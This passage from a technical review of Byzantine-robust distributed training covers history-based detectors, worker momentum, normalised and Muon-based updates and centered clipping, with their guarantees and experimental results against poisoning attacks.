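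A permanent ban also excludes workers that fail temporarily and then recover. To let such workers return, the server can put every worker back on the trusted list at the end of each long window, because the proof only requires the conditions to hold within a window. Accuracy stayed high under the variance attack with resets every six epochs, or about 3,000 iterations. If the server again needs up to 150 iterations to catch the attackers after each reset, they are active at most 5% of the time.

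### Where the proofs need light-tailed noise

Both proofs use Pinelis's inequality. If T random vectors each have length at most V and mean zero given the past, the probability that their sum is longer than V√(2T·ln(2/q)) is at most q. Because q appears only inside a logarithm, the server can use a tiny failure probability for every worker in every round without raising the threshold much.

If the noise only has finite variance σ², the standard tool is Doob's maximal inequality, a version of Chebyshev's inequality that covers all rounds at once. It guarantees, with probability 1 − p, that all n sums stay within σ√(nT/p). With 100 workers, 10,000 rounds and p = 0.01, the bound on honest sums is 10,000σ, compared with about 920V under bounded noise. The finite-variance bound is about eleven times looser when V is close to σ, but becomes tighter if rare examples make V more than about eleven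 times σ.

Karimireddy and colleagues object that assuming bounded noise excludes even Gaussian noise. A footnote in the SafeguardSGD paper partly addresses this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues state there, without writing out the proof, that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if the probability of noise with norm greater than t is at most 2·exp(−t²/2V²). Gaussian noise meets this condition. Their theorem still does not cover noise that has only finite variance, and if the variance is infinite, honest workers' sums can grow faster than the square root of the number of steps.

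### Disputes about removal

Karimireddy and colleagues raised three practical objections to SafeguardSGD, the first of which concerns the order of its steps. The server updates the model using the workers it trusted at the end of the previous round, then decides whom to remove. An attacker can therefore behave well until it sends one enormous vector, which the server applies before removing the attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this by having four of ten workers send Gaussian vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸ in either the first or the 2,000th iteration, and found that a single such round ruined the training beyond recovery.

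Allen-Zhu and colleagues anticipated such messages. They note that a server can easily catch any gradient more than 2V from the majority, and suggest adding the check that ByzantineSGD already applies before each step. This answers the objection in principle, since the failure comes from a missing check rather than from the use of history. But the algorithm as printed is unsafe, and adding the check requires a usable estimate of V.

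The second objection is that permanent removal is risky and that resets make the result sensitive to the window length. Under the proof's noise assumption, the server keeps every honest worker with high probability, so the risk depends on how well that assumption holds. When all workers sample from the same data, a mistaken ban loses only some computing power, but it loses more if the banned worker held data that no one else had. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used the same window lengths against every attack, which is some evidence that the lengths need little adjustment.

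Karimireddy and colleagues also objected that SafeguardSGD used different thresholds for different attacks, although a real attacker can change its method after the operator has tuned the thresholds. The later version of the paper describes an automatic rule. For each worker, the server finds the radius around that worker's sum that contains just over half of all workers' sums. It uses the worker with the smallest radius, S, as the reference and removes any worker whose distance from it exceeds 1.5 times the larger of S and 5. (One sentence in the paper has "smaller" instead of "larger", but the removal condition that follows it uses the larger.) The rule adapts to the observed spread and needs no tuning for each attack. The constant 5 still depends on the model and batch size, because Allen-Zhu and colleagues chose it to match the length of a typical gradient at the start of training. The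 main text also says an operator must first run the task on an honest worker, while the appendix says the new version avoids this.

### Predicting a worker's next update

Other detectors use history to forecast what a worker should send next. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, proposed a detector of this kind for federated learning. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) sets out its steps. The server predicts

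ĝ_{i,t} = g_{i,t−1} + Ĥ(x_t − x_{t−1})

where Ĥ estimates how the gradient changes as the parameters move. It measures the distance between prediction and message, divides by the total distance for all workers, and averages the result over recent rounds to get a suspicion score. A statistical test then decides whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, the server splits the workers into two groups and keeps the group with the lower scores.

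This tests whether a worker is consistent, and a dishonest worker can be. A constant false shift appears in both g_{i,t−1} and g_{i,t}, so it cancels in the prediction error. An honest worker's noise remains, giving the prediction error a variance of 2σ² if Ĥ is accurate and all workers share the same data. Attackers who send the average of several honest gradients plus a constant shift have less noise, so they get lower suspicion scores than honest workers. FLDetector could then keep the attackers and discard the honest workers. The formula is therefore badly suited to catching the steady, hidden shifts that running sums detect.

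*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes attackers who deliberately keep their malicious updates consistent from round to round, and reports that this makes FLDetector ineffective. In *ACE* (2024), malicious workers forecast the next global model with the same kind of estimate FLDetector uses, to raise the score the server gives their contributions.

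Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, forecast all the workers together. Their filter, FLANDERS, arranges the models that workers send in round t as the columns of a matrix Θ_t and fits

Θ_t ≈ AΘ_{t−1}B

where A mixes parameters and B mixes workers. The server discards the columns furthest from the forecast. It also replaces them before fitting the next forecast, since otherwise two similar malicious models in a row would make the second look normal. Fitting A for a whole network would be too expensive, so the experiments used a random sample of 500 parameters.

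FLANDERS relies on honest models being more predictable than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues checked this by comparing one honest and one malicious worker over 50 rounds on MNIST, and found a significant difference for all four attacks they tried. In their main tests, 20% of the 100 workers were malicious, and FLANDERS identified exactly those workers in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Against one optimised attack on MNIST, however, only 13% of the workers it flagged were malicious. For FLDetector, that share was no better than guessing, at between 18% and 22% throughout.

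The experiment put FLDetector at a disadvantage by choosing new malicious workers at random in every round. FLDetector's averaged scores work best when the same workers stay malicious, as Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge. For both detectors, the share of flagged workers who were malicious equalled the share of malicious workers who were flagged. That happens only when a detector flags exactly as many workers as there are attackers, so the tests seem to have supplied the true number, which a real server wouldn't know. Implementations also vary. The formula for FLDetector in *FedSECA* (2024) multiplies Ĥ by the worker's current gradient instead of the change in parameters.

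FLANDERS also made no mistakes when 80% of workers were malicious. This result covers only four attacks, so it doesn't contradict the rule that no method can withstand a Byzantine majority. A malicious majority that trained normally on a different task would be just as predictable as the honest workers.

Later methods use evidence from outside the sequence of updates. In SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), the server builds a synthetic dataset from the series of past global models and uses it to tell honest workers from malicious ones. The method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) starts once someone finds an input that the finished model misclassifies. The server uses stored updates to add up how much each worker pushed the model towards the wrong label. Comparing this with the same worker's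 influence on an ordinary input helps to separate attackers from honest workers. The method can identify those responsible for a backdoor, but only after the damage is done and only if the server has kept the updates. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) concerns attacks in which coordinated workers manipulate their gradients to defeat a server's defences.

### Reputation scores

A server can give a suspected worker less weight instead of removing it. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* (2021) describes earlier work that rates each worker with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that here infers the unobserved quality of a worker's updates from a sequence of observations. A single mistake does less harm under a gradual rating than under a permanent ban. Karimireddy and colleagues object that reputation schemes must trust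 workers to report correct statistics, though this does not apply to a score that the server computes from the gradients alone. Such a score is still vulnerable to an attack similar to the one that defeated ByzantineSGD, in which a worker builds a good reputation by behaving honestly for a long time and then attacks briefly while its score is still high.

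## Averaging each worker's gradients over time

With worker momentum, each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one, and the server combines these averages with an ordinary robust aggregation rule. Detectors and reputation scores require the server to assign each worker a level of trust, and attackers can exploit whatever rule it uses to do so. Worker momentum avoids this problem because the server removes nobody and keeps no scores, so an attacker gains nothing by behaving honestly for a while first.

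### One round with worker momentum

Let a be the weight on the new gradient and β = 1 − a the weight on the past. Round t then goes as follows.

1. The server sends the parameters x_t to every worker.
2. Each honest worker i draws a mini-batch and computes a stochastic gradient g_{i,t}.
3. It updates its running average, m_{i,t} = (1 − a)m_{i,t−1} + a·g_{i,t}. In the first round it sets m_{i,1} = g_{i,1}.
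4. It sends m_{i,t} to the server. A Byzantine worker may send any vector.
5. The server applies a robust rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, to the n messages. Call the result m̂_t.
6. It takes the step x_{t+1} = x_t − γm̂_t.

Workers send no more data than before, and each stores only one extra vector. Traditional implementations leave out the factor a in step 3, which multiplies the norm of every message by 1/a. Karimireddy and colleagues note that this is equivalent to rescaling the learning rate, but a server that clips messages to a fixed norm must rescale that norm too.

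The lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms does not apply here, even though the rule in step 5 is memoryless, because reshuffling the gradients among the workers in every round would mix different workers' gradients in each running average and change the messages. The averaging must happen before the aggregation, since the bound still covers a server that only averages its own past results, as ordinary momentum does.

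### What averaging does to noise and to a false shift

After many rounds, the noise in an honest worker's average is

a·u_t + a(1 − a)·u_{t−1} + a(1 − a)²·u_{t−2} + …

where u_t is the gradient noise of round t. Noise from different rounds is uncorrelated, so the variances add up:

a²σ²(1 + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)⁴ + …) = a²σ²/(1 − (1 − a)²) = aσ²/(2 − a)

With a = 0.1 the variance is σ²/19, the same as for a plain average of 19 gradients. With a = 0.01 it is σ²/199. A false shift that always points the same way does not average out, so it stands out more as a gets smaller. For a shift of 0.3σ and Gaussian noise:

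| Weight a on the new gradient | Standard deviation of honest messages | The shift in those standard deviations | Honest values beyond the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no momentum) | σ | 0.3 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0.23σ | 1.3 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.07σ | 4.2 | 0.001% |

Attackers can respond by shrinking the shift until it is again only 0.3 standard deviations of an honest message, but then it does less damage. In the earlier example with loss (μ/2)x² and μ = 0.1, a bias of 0.3 left the loss 0.45 above its minimum. With σ = 1 and a = 0.1, the smaller shift reduces the bias to 0.069 and the excess loss to 0.024. At a = 0.01, the excess loss is 0.002. The excess loss is proportional to the square of the bias, so it falls by the same factor as the variance.

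Averaging also makes it possible to distinguish the two problems in the proof of the lower bound. In the worked example with 160 workers and a = 0.01, the workers' averages in problem A cluster around the true gradient with a standard deviation of about 0.07. In problem B, the 128 honest workers have no noise, so their averages are identical whatever the 32 attackers send.

The protection takes time to build. In the first round each honest worker sends a raw gradient, whose noise fades from the average only by a factor of 1 − a per round. This noise takes about 14 rounds to shrink to the size of the long-run noise when a = 0.1, and about 260 when a = 0.01. Farhadkhani and colleagues instead start each average at zero, which keeps the first gradient's weight small but also makes the first steps short.

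### The cost of outdated gradients

A running average contains gradients from parameters that the server has since changed. The average age of a gradient in it is (1 − a)/a rounds, which is 9 rounds at a = 0.1 and 99 at a = 0.01. Let L be the smoothness constant, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. If each step has length γ, a gradient that is k rounds old is wrong by at most kγL, and the running average by at most γL(1 − a)/a. The error from outdated gradients is therefore of order γL/a. (With ordinary steps, whose length is γ‖m̂_t‖, this error also shrinks as the steps get shorter.)

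The noise, meanwhile, shrinks like √a, so the best value of a lies between the extremes. Suppose γL = 0.001 and the noise contributes an error of √a.

- With no averaging, the total is about 1.
- At a = 0.1 it is 0.33.
- The minimum is 0.19, at a ≈ 0.016.
- At a = 0.001 the total is 1.03, so averaging over a thousand rounds is no better than not averaging at all.

A smaller learning rate γ allows a smaller a, because the parameters then move less while the worker averages its gradients. Both convergence proofs below use this by making a depend on γ.

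### From an observation to a proof

Farhadkhani and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault as the first to discuss the benefit of worker momentum against Byzantine workers. In its experiments, momentum helped some robust rules withstand the two attacks published in 2019, but the paper gave no convergence guarantee.

Karimireddy and colleagues supplied one in the same year. Their analysis follows the error e_t, the difference between the momentum and the true gradient. Without attackers, it satisfies

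E‖e_t‖² ≤ (1 − a/2)·E‖e_{t−1}‖² + a²σ² + L²γ²(1 − a)(1 + 2/a)·E‖m_{t−1}‖²

The first term is the old error, which fades. The second is new noise, and the third comes from outdated gradients. The third term contains 1/a, so it can be large when a is small, but a longer step also guarantees a larger reduction in the loss. If a is at least 4Lγ, this reduction offsets the whole term. With Byzantine workers, the aggregation rule adds an error of at most cδ times the spread of the honest momenta, and the theorem sets a = 8Lγ to allow for it.

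What remains is a trade-off in the learning rate. Let F_0 be the excess loss at the start. Up to constants and smaller terms, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

F_0/(γT) + Lγσ²(1/n + cδ)

A larger γ reduces the first part and increases the second. Balancing them gives a bound of order

√(σ²(1/n + δ)/T)

once L, F_0 and c are treated as constants. This tends to zero as T grows, whereas a memoryless method can be stuck at a fixed error however long it runs. The improvement depends on shrinking both γ and a in proportion to 1/√T. With a fixed a, the floor is lower but does not disappear.

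The bound falls in proportion to 1/√T, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + δ. With 25 workers, this sum is 0.04 without attackers and 0.24 with δ = 0.2, so training needs six times as many rounds with these attackers. Raising n from 25 to 100 cuts the rounds by three quarters without attackers, but by only one eighth with δ = 0.2.

SafeguardSGD assumes bounded noise, and its bound is proportional to 1/n + δ². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives twice as many rounds in this example as training without attackers. The bound for worker momentum gives six times as many because it uses a weaker assumption, that the noise has finite variance.

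These comparisons also leave out c, which can be large. For centered clipping, a rule that shortens messages far from the previous round's result, the proof gives c = 4,000 and holds only for δ up to 0.1. With two Byzantine workers out of 25, the bound without c gives three times as many rounds as training without attackers, but including c raises this to about 8,000 times as many. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants. The theorem shows how the number of rounds depends on n, δ and σ, but an operator can't use it to decide how long to train.

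### Guarantees for the standard rules

Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the theory to six standard rules and to any Byzantine share below one half. They require only that the distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest messages be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest messages. They call this property resilient averaging. No rule can have λ below f/(n − f), where f = δn is the number of Byzantine workers. For 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, this limit is 0.25.

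Minimum diameter averaging comes closest to the limit, with λ = 0.5. It finds the n − f messages that lie closest together, measured by the largest distance between any two of them, and averages those. The bounds for the other rules are about 2.0 for the geometric median, 2.2 for both the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, and 5.6 for the coordinate-wise median. However, minimum diameter averaging takes a lot of computation because the server has to search through the possible groups of n − f messages. With 25 workers, there are 53,130 groups if five are Byzantine and about 4.5 million if 11 are.

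Their proof splits the error into the disagreement among honest momenta, which makes attackers harder to detect, and the distance between the average honest momentum and the true gradient. More averaging reduces the disagreement but increases the distance. Their choice of β makes a about 12Lγ when γ is small, close to the 8Lγ of the earlier proof.

This generality makes the rate looser. For minimum diameter averaging, the δ in 1/n + δ becomes a term of order f²/(n − f), which is 1.25 instead of 0.2 in the example with 25 workers. At a fixed δ, this term grows with n because λ multiplies the largest distance between honest messages, and among many workers one unusual message can make that distance much larger than the typical one. The (δ, κ)-robustness of Allouah and colleagues avoids this problem by using the variance of the honest messages instead.

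### Tests with 25 workers

Both groups tested worker momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 100 epochs on mini-batches of 32 images. Five workers were Byzantine, except in the attack from *Fall of Empires*, which they strengthened by using 11. Momentum generally improved all five rules they tried, especially against the two 2019 attacks, and heavier averaging made training more stable.

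Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a larger study, with 7,560 training runs on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller network for 2,500 rounds with mini-batches of 50. With five Byzantine workers and β = 0.99 (a = 0.01), every resilient averaging rule they tested reached an accuracy similar to that of training without attackers, under all four attacks. With β = 0, the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues greatly reduced the accuracy reached with the same rules.

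Momentum did not help comparative gradient elimination, which does not meet the definition of resilient averaging and did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. At β = 0.99, centered clipping did well against the small-shift attack but much worse against workers that trained on wrong labels, although β = 0.9 could give good results. An operator does not know which attack to expect, so this sensitivity to β is a practical weakness.

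Momentum does not always work as well as it did at a = 0.01. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) reports an experiment in which eight workers trained ResNet-20 with a = 0.1, and three of them used the small-shift attack. With mini-batches of 32, the coordinate-wise median reached 33.1% accuracy, compared with 92.3% without an attack. This experiment used shorter averaging than the one at a = 0.01 and also had a higher share of Byzantine workers, 37.5% instead of 20%.

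### Larger batches instead of longer averages

A worker can also reduce its noise by using more data in each round. The average gradient over a mini-batch of B examples has 1/B of the variance of a single example's gradient, and none of the gradients in it are outdated. Momentum with a = 0.1 therefore reduces the noise as much as a batch 19 times larger, without computing any extra gradients.

The choice is harder when total computation is fixed, because doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. Yang, Shi and Li (2024) analysed this case in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, starting from the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues. The leading term of that bound becomes √(σ²(1/n + δ)/(TB)), where σ² is now the variance for one example. A fixed budget fixes TB, the number of steps times the batch size, so the batch size does not affect the leading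 term.

The smaller terms decide the matter. One falls as B grows, because larger batches reduce the noise in the first round, before any averaging. Another rises because there are fewer steps. The batch size that minimises the whole bound is proportional to

[cδ(1 + cδn)/(1 − δ)]^(1/3)

and so increases with δ. With eight workers and c = 1, going from one Byzantine worker to three doubles it, for the same number of honest gradients. Yang and colleagues caution that a smaller bound gives a better worst-case guarantee but not necessarily a better model.

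The experimental results are consistent with the direction of this result. Yang and colleagues trained for 160 epochs with a = 0.1 under the small-shift attack, using batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 per worker. The table gives each rule's best accuracy and the batch size that achieved it.

| Rule | No attackers | 1 of 8 Byzantine | 3 of 8 Byzantine | 3 of 8 Byzantine, batch kept at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
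| Krum | 91.1% (32) | 85.7% (512) | 83.5% (1,024) | 38.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.0% (32) | 89.7% (128) | 87.6% (256) | 63.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 92.3% (32) | 89.2% (128) | 83.3% (512) | 33.1% |

Larger batches also cut training time, from about 2,000 seconds at a batch size of 32 to 310 seconds at 1,024, because the workers and server communicate less often.

The comparison shows that a = 0.1 was too little averaging, but not whether a smaller a would have worked as well as a larger batch, because Yang and colleagues kept a at 0.1 throughout. Raising the batch size from 32 to 512 cuts the variance by a factor of 16, and so would lowering a to about 0.007. Training at a batch size of 32 takes about 31,000 steps, which is enough for such long averages.

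### Steps of fixed length

Large batches have a cost even without attackers. The coordinate-wise median's accuracy fell from 92.3% at a batch size of 32 to 84.1% at 1,024. To reduce this loss, Yang and colleagues borrowed a technique from ordinary large-batch training and divided the aggregated momentum by its length:

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ·m̂_t/‖m̂_t‖

Every step now has length γ, so attackers can change its direction but not its length. This would help against the attack that shortened SafeguardSGD's steps to 0.36 times their proper length, because those steps still pointed in the right direction.

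A short calculation shows how much error such a step can tolerate. Write m̂ = ∇f + e, where e is the total error from noise, outdated gradients and attackers. The step reduces the loss, to first order, by γ times the inner product of ∇f with m̂/‖m̂‖. This inner product is at least ‖m̂‖ − ‖e‖, and ‖m̂‖ is at least ‖∇f‖ − ‖e‖. The loss therefore changes by at most

−γ‖∇f‖ + 2γ‖e‖ + Lγ²/2

With a small enough γ, the loss falls whenever the error is less than half as long as the gradient. But the steps do not shrink near a minimum, so the learning rate has to decrease or the parameters will keep overshooting.

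Yang and colleagues proved that with this method, ByzSGDnm, the average length of the gradient falls as T^(−1/4), assuming finite variance and the same data distribution for every worker. This is the same order as the best possible rate without attackers.

In the tests with three Byzantine workers out of eight, normalising raised the best accuracy under the small-shift attack from 83.3% to 86.0% for the coordinate-wise median and from 87.6% to 89.1% for the geometric median. The gain was largest where the unnormalised method did worst. At a batch size of 32, accuracy with the coordinate-wise median rose from 33.1% to 61.3%. Normalising made little difference against workers that sent −10 times their true values, which are easy to reject. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack, Krum stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, with or without normalising, but its guarantee doesn't cover three Byzantine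 workers out of eight.

### Byz-NSGDM

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, independently studied nearly the same algorithm, called Byz-NSGDM, for a wider class of losses. Ordinary smoothness requires a single constant L that bounds how fast the slope changes everywhere. The loss x⁴ has no such constant because its slope changes ever faster as x grows. Bolatov and colleagues replace L with L_0 + L_1‖∇f‖, which grows with the gradient. Using steps of fixed length avoids a problem with ordinary steps, which can be too long exactly where the slope changes fastest.

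Their theorem also allows workers to have different data. For a run of K rounds it sets a to about 1/√K and γ proportional to K^(−3/4). After 10,000 rounds, for example, a is 0.01. The smallest expected gradient length during the run is then at most

O(K^(−1/4)) + 4κζ

where ζ measures how much honest workers' true gradients differ. (Their κ multiplies distances instead of squared distances, so its values differ from those given earlier.) The first part shrinks slowly: making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The second part does not shrink at all, because averaging over time cannot remove a lasting difference between workers.

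The proof assumes that the noise has finite variance. Bolatov and colleagues remark that an existing analysis of normalised SGD could extend the proof to heavy-tailed noise, but they do not do this.

The experiments on Byz-NSGDM used MNIST with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. The images were sorted by label before being divided, so each worker saw only a few digits. When attackers sent negated gradients, Byz-NSGDM reached about 86% accuracy. Ordinary steps with worker momentum reached 81.8% with a decreasing learning rate and between 76.5% and 78.8% with a constant one. No method was clearly better against wrong labels, or against attackers that behaved honestly for 50 rounds and then sent −2 times the average honest gradient.

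A second test trained a language model with about 400,000 parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between. All the methods reduced it from more than 60 to between about 10 and 12, and Byz-NSGDM was best or close to best in most combinations of attack and rule. The experiments kept a at 0.1 and used a different learning-rate schedule from the theorem, so they test the algorithm without using the settings its guarantee requires. On MNIST, values of a from 0.01 to 0.1 worked better than larger ones.

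### Byzantine-Robust Muon

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) applies the same idea to Muon, an optimiser that has performed well in training large language models. Muon treats the momentum for each layer as a matrix. A matrix can stretch its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon keeps the directions and sets every factor to 1. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1, Muon gives 1 and 1, while ordinary normalisation gives about 1 and 0.03, which puts almost the whole step in the first direction. In practice, Muon approximates this with five rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations.

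Workers compute momentum and the server aggregates it as before, but the final step changes. The analysis still assumes finite variance, and the noise in its bound comes from the same quantity, aσ²/(2 − a). Measuring errors in a way that suits matrices multiplies the noise by up to the square root of the smaller matrix dimension, or about 23 for a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. The main theorem also uses a weaker measure of aggregation quality, under which the attackers' influence need not be small even when there are few of them. The worst-case error under this measure is at least half the typical distance between honest messages. Malinovsky and colleagues give separate guarantees under a stronger condition on the aggregation rule.

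In the main image tests, 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds with a = 0.1 and very different data on each worker. The server averaged messages in pairs before taking an approximate geometric median. Under an attack that adapts to the training, Muon reached 74.0% accuracy with ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters. The next best update, which uses only the sign of each coordinate, reached 41.3%. Accuracy on the worst class was much lower, at 25.1%.

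Most of that lead has little to do with attackers. Without an attack, Muon reached 88.6% in the same number of rounds, while normalising each layer to a fixed length reached only 50.8%. To separate speed from robustness, Malinovsky and colleagues started both methods from the same trained model and ran 200 more rounds. Their accuracies without an attack were then almost equal, at 91.4% and 90.8%. When attackers sent a large negative multiple of the honest average, Muon reached 85.0% and the other method 82.4%. This attack reduced Muon's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points less than the other method's (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.3). Under a second attack, the difference was 0.8 points and the interval included zero.

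They also trained a 38-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with seven honest workers and two Byzantine ones. The table shows perplexity per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Server update | No attack | Directional attack | Negative multiple of the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5.04 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| Normalised SGD | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.60 |
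| AdamW | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.32 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

AdamW is a standard optimiser for language models, and in this test it used no worker momentum. The largest difference in robustness is between plain SGD and the other three. Negative multiples raised SGD's perplexity by about 60% but hardly affected normalised SGD or Muon, which is expected if these attacks mainly shorten the step. Muon already outperformed AdamW without an attack, and the two worsened by similar amounts under the directional attack. SGD's learning rate was the largest of those tried, so a better rate might have narrowed its gap.

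The same paper includes one of the few direct tests of how much averaging is best. With ResNet-18 and the adaptive attack, Muon's accuracy was 73.4% with no averaging, 82.7% at a = 0.3, 74.0% at a = 0.1 and 51.0% at a = 0.03, so too much averaging can be worse than none. At a = 0.03, the gradients in each average are about 32 rounds old, which is a long time in a run of only 500 rounds with steps of fixed length. Farhadkhani and colleagues had good results with a = 0.01, but over 2,500 rounds and with similar data on every worker. An operator therefore cannot copy a value of a from one system to another.

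## Clipping updates around the previous round's result

Karimireddy and colleagues paired worker momentum with an aggregation rule of their own, centered clipping, which also uses the past. The server takes the last round's aggregate as a centre v and limits how far each new message can pull the result away from it:

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is worker i's message and τ is the clipping radius. The server leaves a message unchanged if it is within τ of the centre, and moves a more distant one towards the centre until it is exactly τ away. The server can then repeat the calculation with v_new as the centre, but by default it runs the calculation only once.

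Suppose nine honest workers send 1 and one Byzantine worker sends 1,000, so the plain average is 100.9. With centre 0 and clipping radius τ = 2, the honest messages count in full and the false one counts as 2, which gives (9 + 2)/10 = 1.1. When the centre moves to 1.1, each honest message contributes −0.1 and the false one contributes 2, so the result moves to 1.21. The next iteration gives 1.221, and the sequence approaches 1.222, where the nine honest contributions of −0.222 balance the false one. More iterations do not remove the false message's influence, because it lies outside the radius every time and always contributes 2. A false message of a million would have the same effect.

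A good centre allows a smaller radius. With a radius of τ = 0.1 and centre 0, the server clips the honest messages too, and the result takes ten iterations to reach 1. If the centre starts at 1, one iteration gives 1.01.

### Between the average and the median

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, describe the point x that repeated clipping converges to. There the clipped differences cancel:

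Σ (x_i − x) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − x‖) = 0

If τ is very large, the server clips nothing and x is the average. As τ shrinks toward zero, the server clips almost everything and x approaches the geometric median. For the earlier messages 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.4 and −10, x is −0.4 at τ = 100, 1.75 at τ = 1, and 1.9 (the median) at τ = 0.1.

The equation does not contain the starting centre, so a server that repeats the clipping until it converges ends up with a memoryless rule and loses the benefit of history.

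Even with one iteration, the centre reflects only the group's combined result, not what each worker sent. The lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms therefore applies to centered clipping unless the workers also use momentum. In a CIFAR-10 test by Karimireddy and colleagues, the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues significantly reduced the accuracy of centered clipping and the other rules.

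### The guarantee and its three sources of error

Let x̄ be the honest average and ρ² the bound on the expected squared distance between two honest messages. For δ up to 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues state that after l iterations from a starting centre v_0,

E‖v_l − x̄‖² ≤ 3(9.7δ)^l · E‖v_0 − x̄‖² + 4,000δρ²

The first term is the error remaining from the starting centre. Each iteration reduces it about tenfold at δ = 0.01, but by only 3% at δ = 0.1. The second term does not shrink with further iterations, and at δ = 0.1 it allows the result to be 20ρ from the honest average.

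The proof begins with one iteration that starts from a centre within distance B of μ, the expected honest message. Error can enter this iteration in three ways.

- **Bias from clipping honest messages.** Clipping can shift the honest average, especially when the noise is skewed. The server shortens a message only if its distance from the centre exceeds τ, so the length it removes is at most ‖x_i − v‖²/τ. On average this is of order (ρ² + B²)/τ, which gives a squared error of order (ρ² + B²)²/τ².
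- **Variance of the honest messages.** Clipping does not increase their variance. Averaging at least n/2 of them leaves at most 2ρ²/n, which is no more than 2δρ² if there is at least one Byzantine worker.
- **The attackers' pull.** After clipping, each false message is within τ of the centre and so within τ + B of μ. False messages make up a share δ of the average, so they add a squared error of at most δ²(τ + B)².

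A larger radius reduces the bias but lets the attackers shift the result further. These two effects balance when τ² is of order (ρ² + B²)/δ, and each is then of order δ(ρ² + B²). The argument assumes only that the noise has finite variance, so the noise can be asymmetric or have several peaks.

One iteration leaves a squared error of about 8δB² + 22δρ². If the centre is within ρ of μ, the error is at most about 30δρ². This is the best possible order, so further iterations could improve only the constant. If the centre is 10ρ away and δ = 0.01, one iteration leaves about 8ρ², and more iterations help. Worker momentum makes the centre likely to be close to μ, because each new honest average keeps a share 1 − a of the previous one.

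The much larger constant of 4,000 applies when the server has no good centre. The centre must be independent of the messages being clipped, so the proof splits the workers at random. Repeated clipping on two thirds of them produces the centre, and one last iteration uses the remaining third. The proof bounds the centre's squared error by 154ρ², and the last iteration multiplies this by 24δ, which gives most of the 4,000δρ².

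The limit on δ also comes from this split. The larger group may contain a Byzantine share of up to 1.5δ, and each iteration in that group multiplies the old error by about 9.7δ, so the error shrinks only if δ is below 1/9.7, or about 10%.

The servers in the experiments don't split their workers this way. Karimireddy and colleagues call the split a technicality and expect the simpler algorithm to have a similar guarantee, but leave the proof to future work. With worker momentum, the independence condition fails in practice, because the new messages still contain many of the gradients that produced the centre.

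### Choosing the radius

The proof's constants require

τ² = (√3/2)(1 − δ)(4ρ² + 4B²/3)/δ

(The printed formula has 4/√3 in place of √3/2, which makes the radius about 1.6 times too large for the constants that follow.) If B = ρ, the corrected formula gives τ ≈ 6.4ρ at δ = 0.1 and 21ρ at δ = 0.01. An operator knows none of these quantities exactly. Farhadkhani and colleagues call it impractical to require the gradient variance and a starting guess of known accuracy, neither of which the other rules they study need. Similarly, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) want rules that don't require knowing how far apart the honest messages are, but the existing analysis of centered clipping does require this.

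Karimireddy and colleagues used a clipping radius of τ = 100 and one clipping iteration in almost all their experiments. To check this choice, they tested radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five iterations, training on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and no momentum. Final accuracy was stable across all nine combinations, which they take as support for using a single iteration.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks because none of the four attacks in those experiments relied on enormous messages. At τ = 1,000 the server probably clipped very little, so the rule was close to plain averaging. Baruch and colleagues had found plain averaging more resistant to their small shifts than the robust rules. With that radius, five attackers out of 25 could move the server's result by 200 in one round by sending enormous messages. In a separate test with τ = 100, centered clipping did withstand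 the enormous random vectors, with a standard deviation of 10⁸, that had ruined SafeguardSGD.

The momentum tests with 25 workers suggest that the method can tolerate a larger share of attackers than the proved 10%. The main text mostly gives the number of attackers as five, while the appendix gives it as 11 throughout, but both are well above 10% of the workers. Centered clipping with momentum had the best accuracy in almost every comparison, so the 10% limit may be due more to the proof than to the method.

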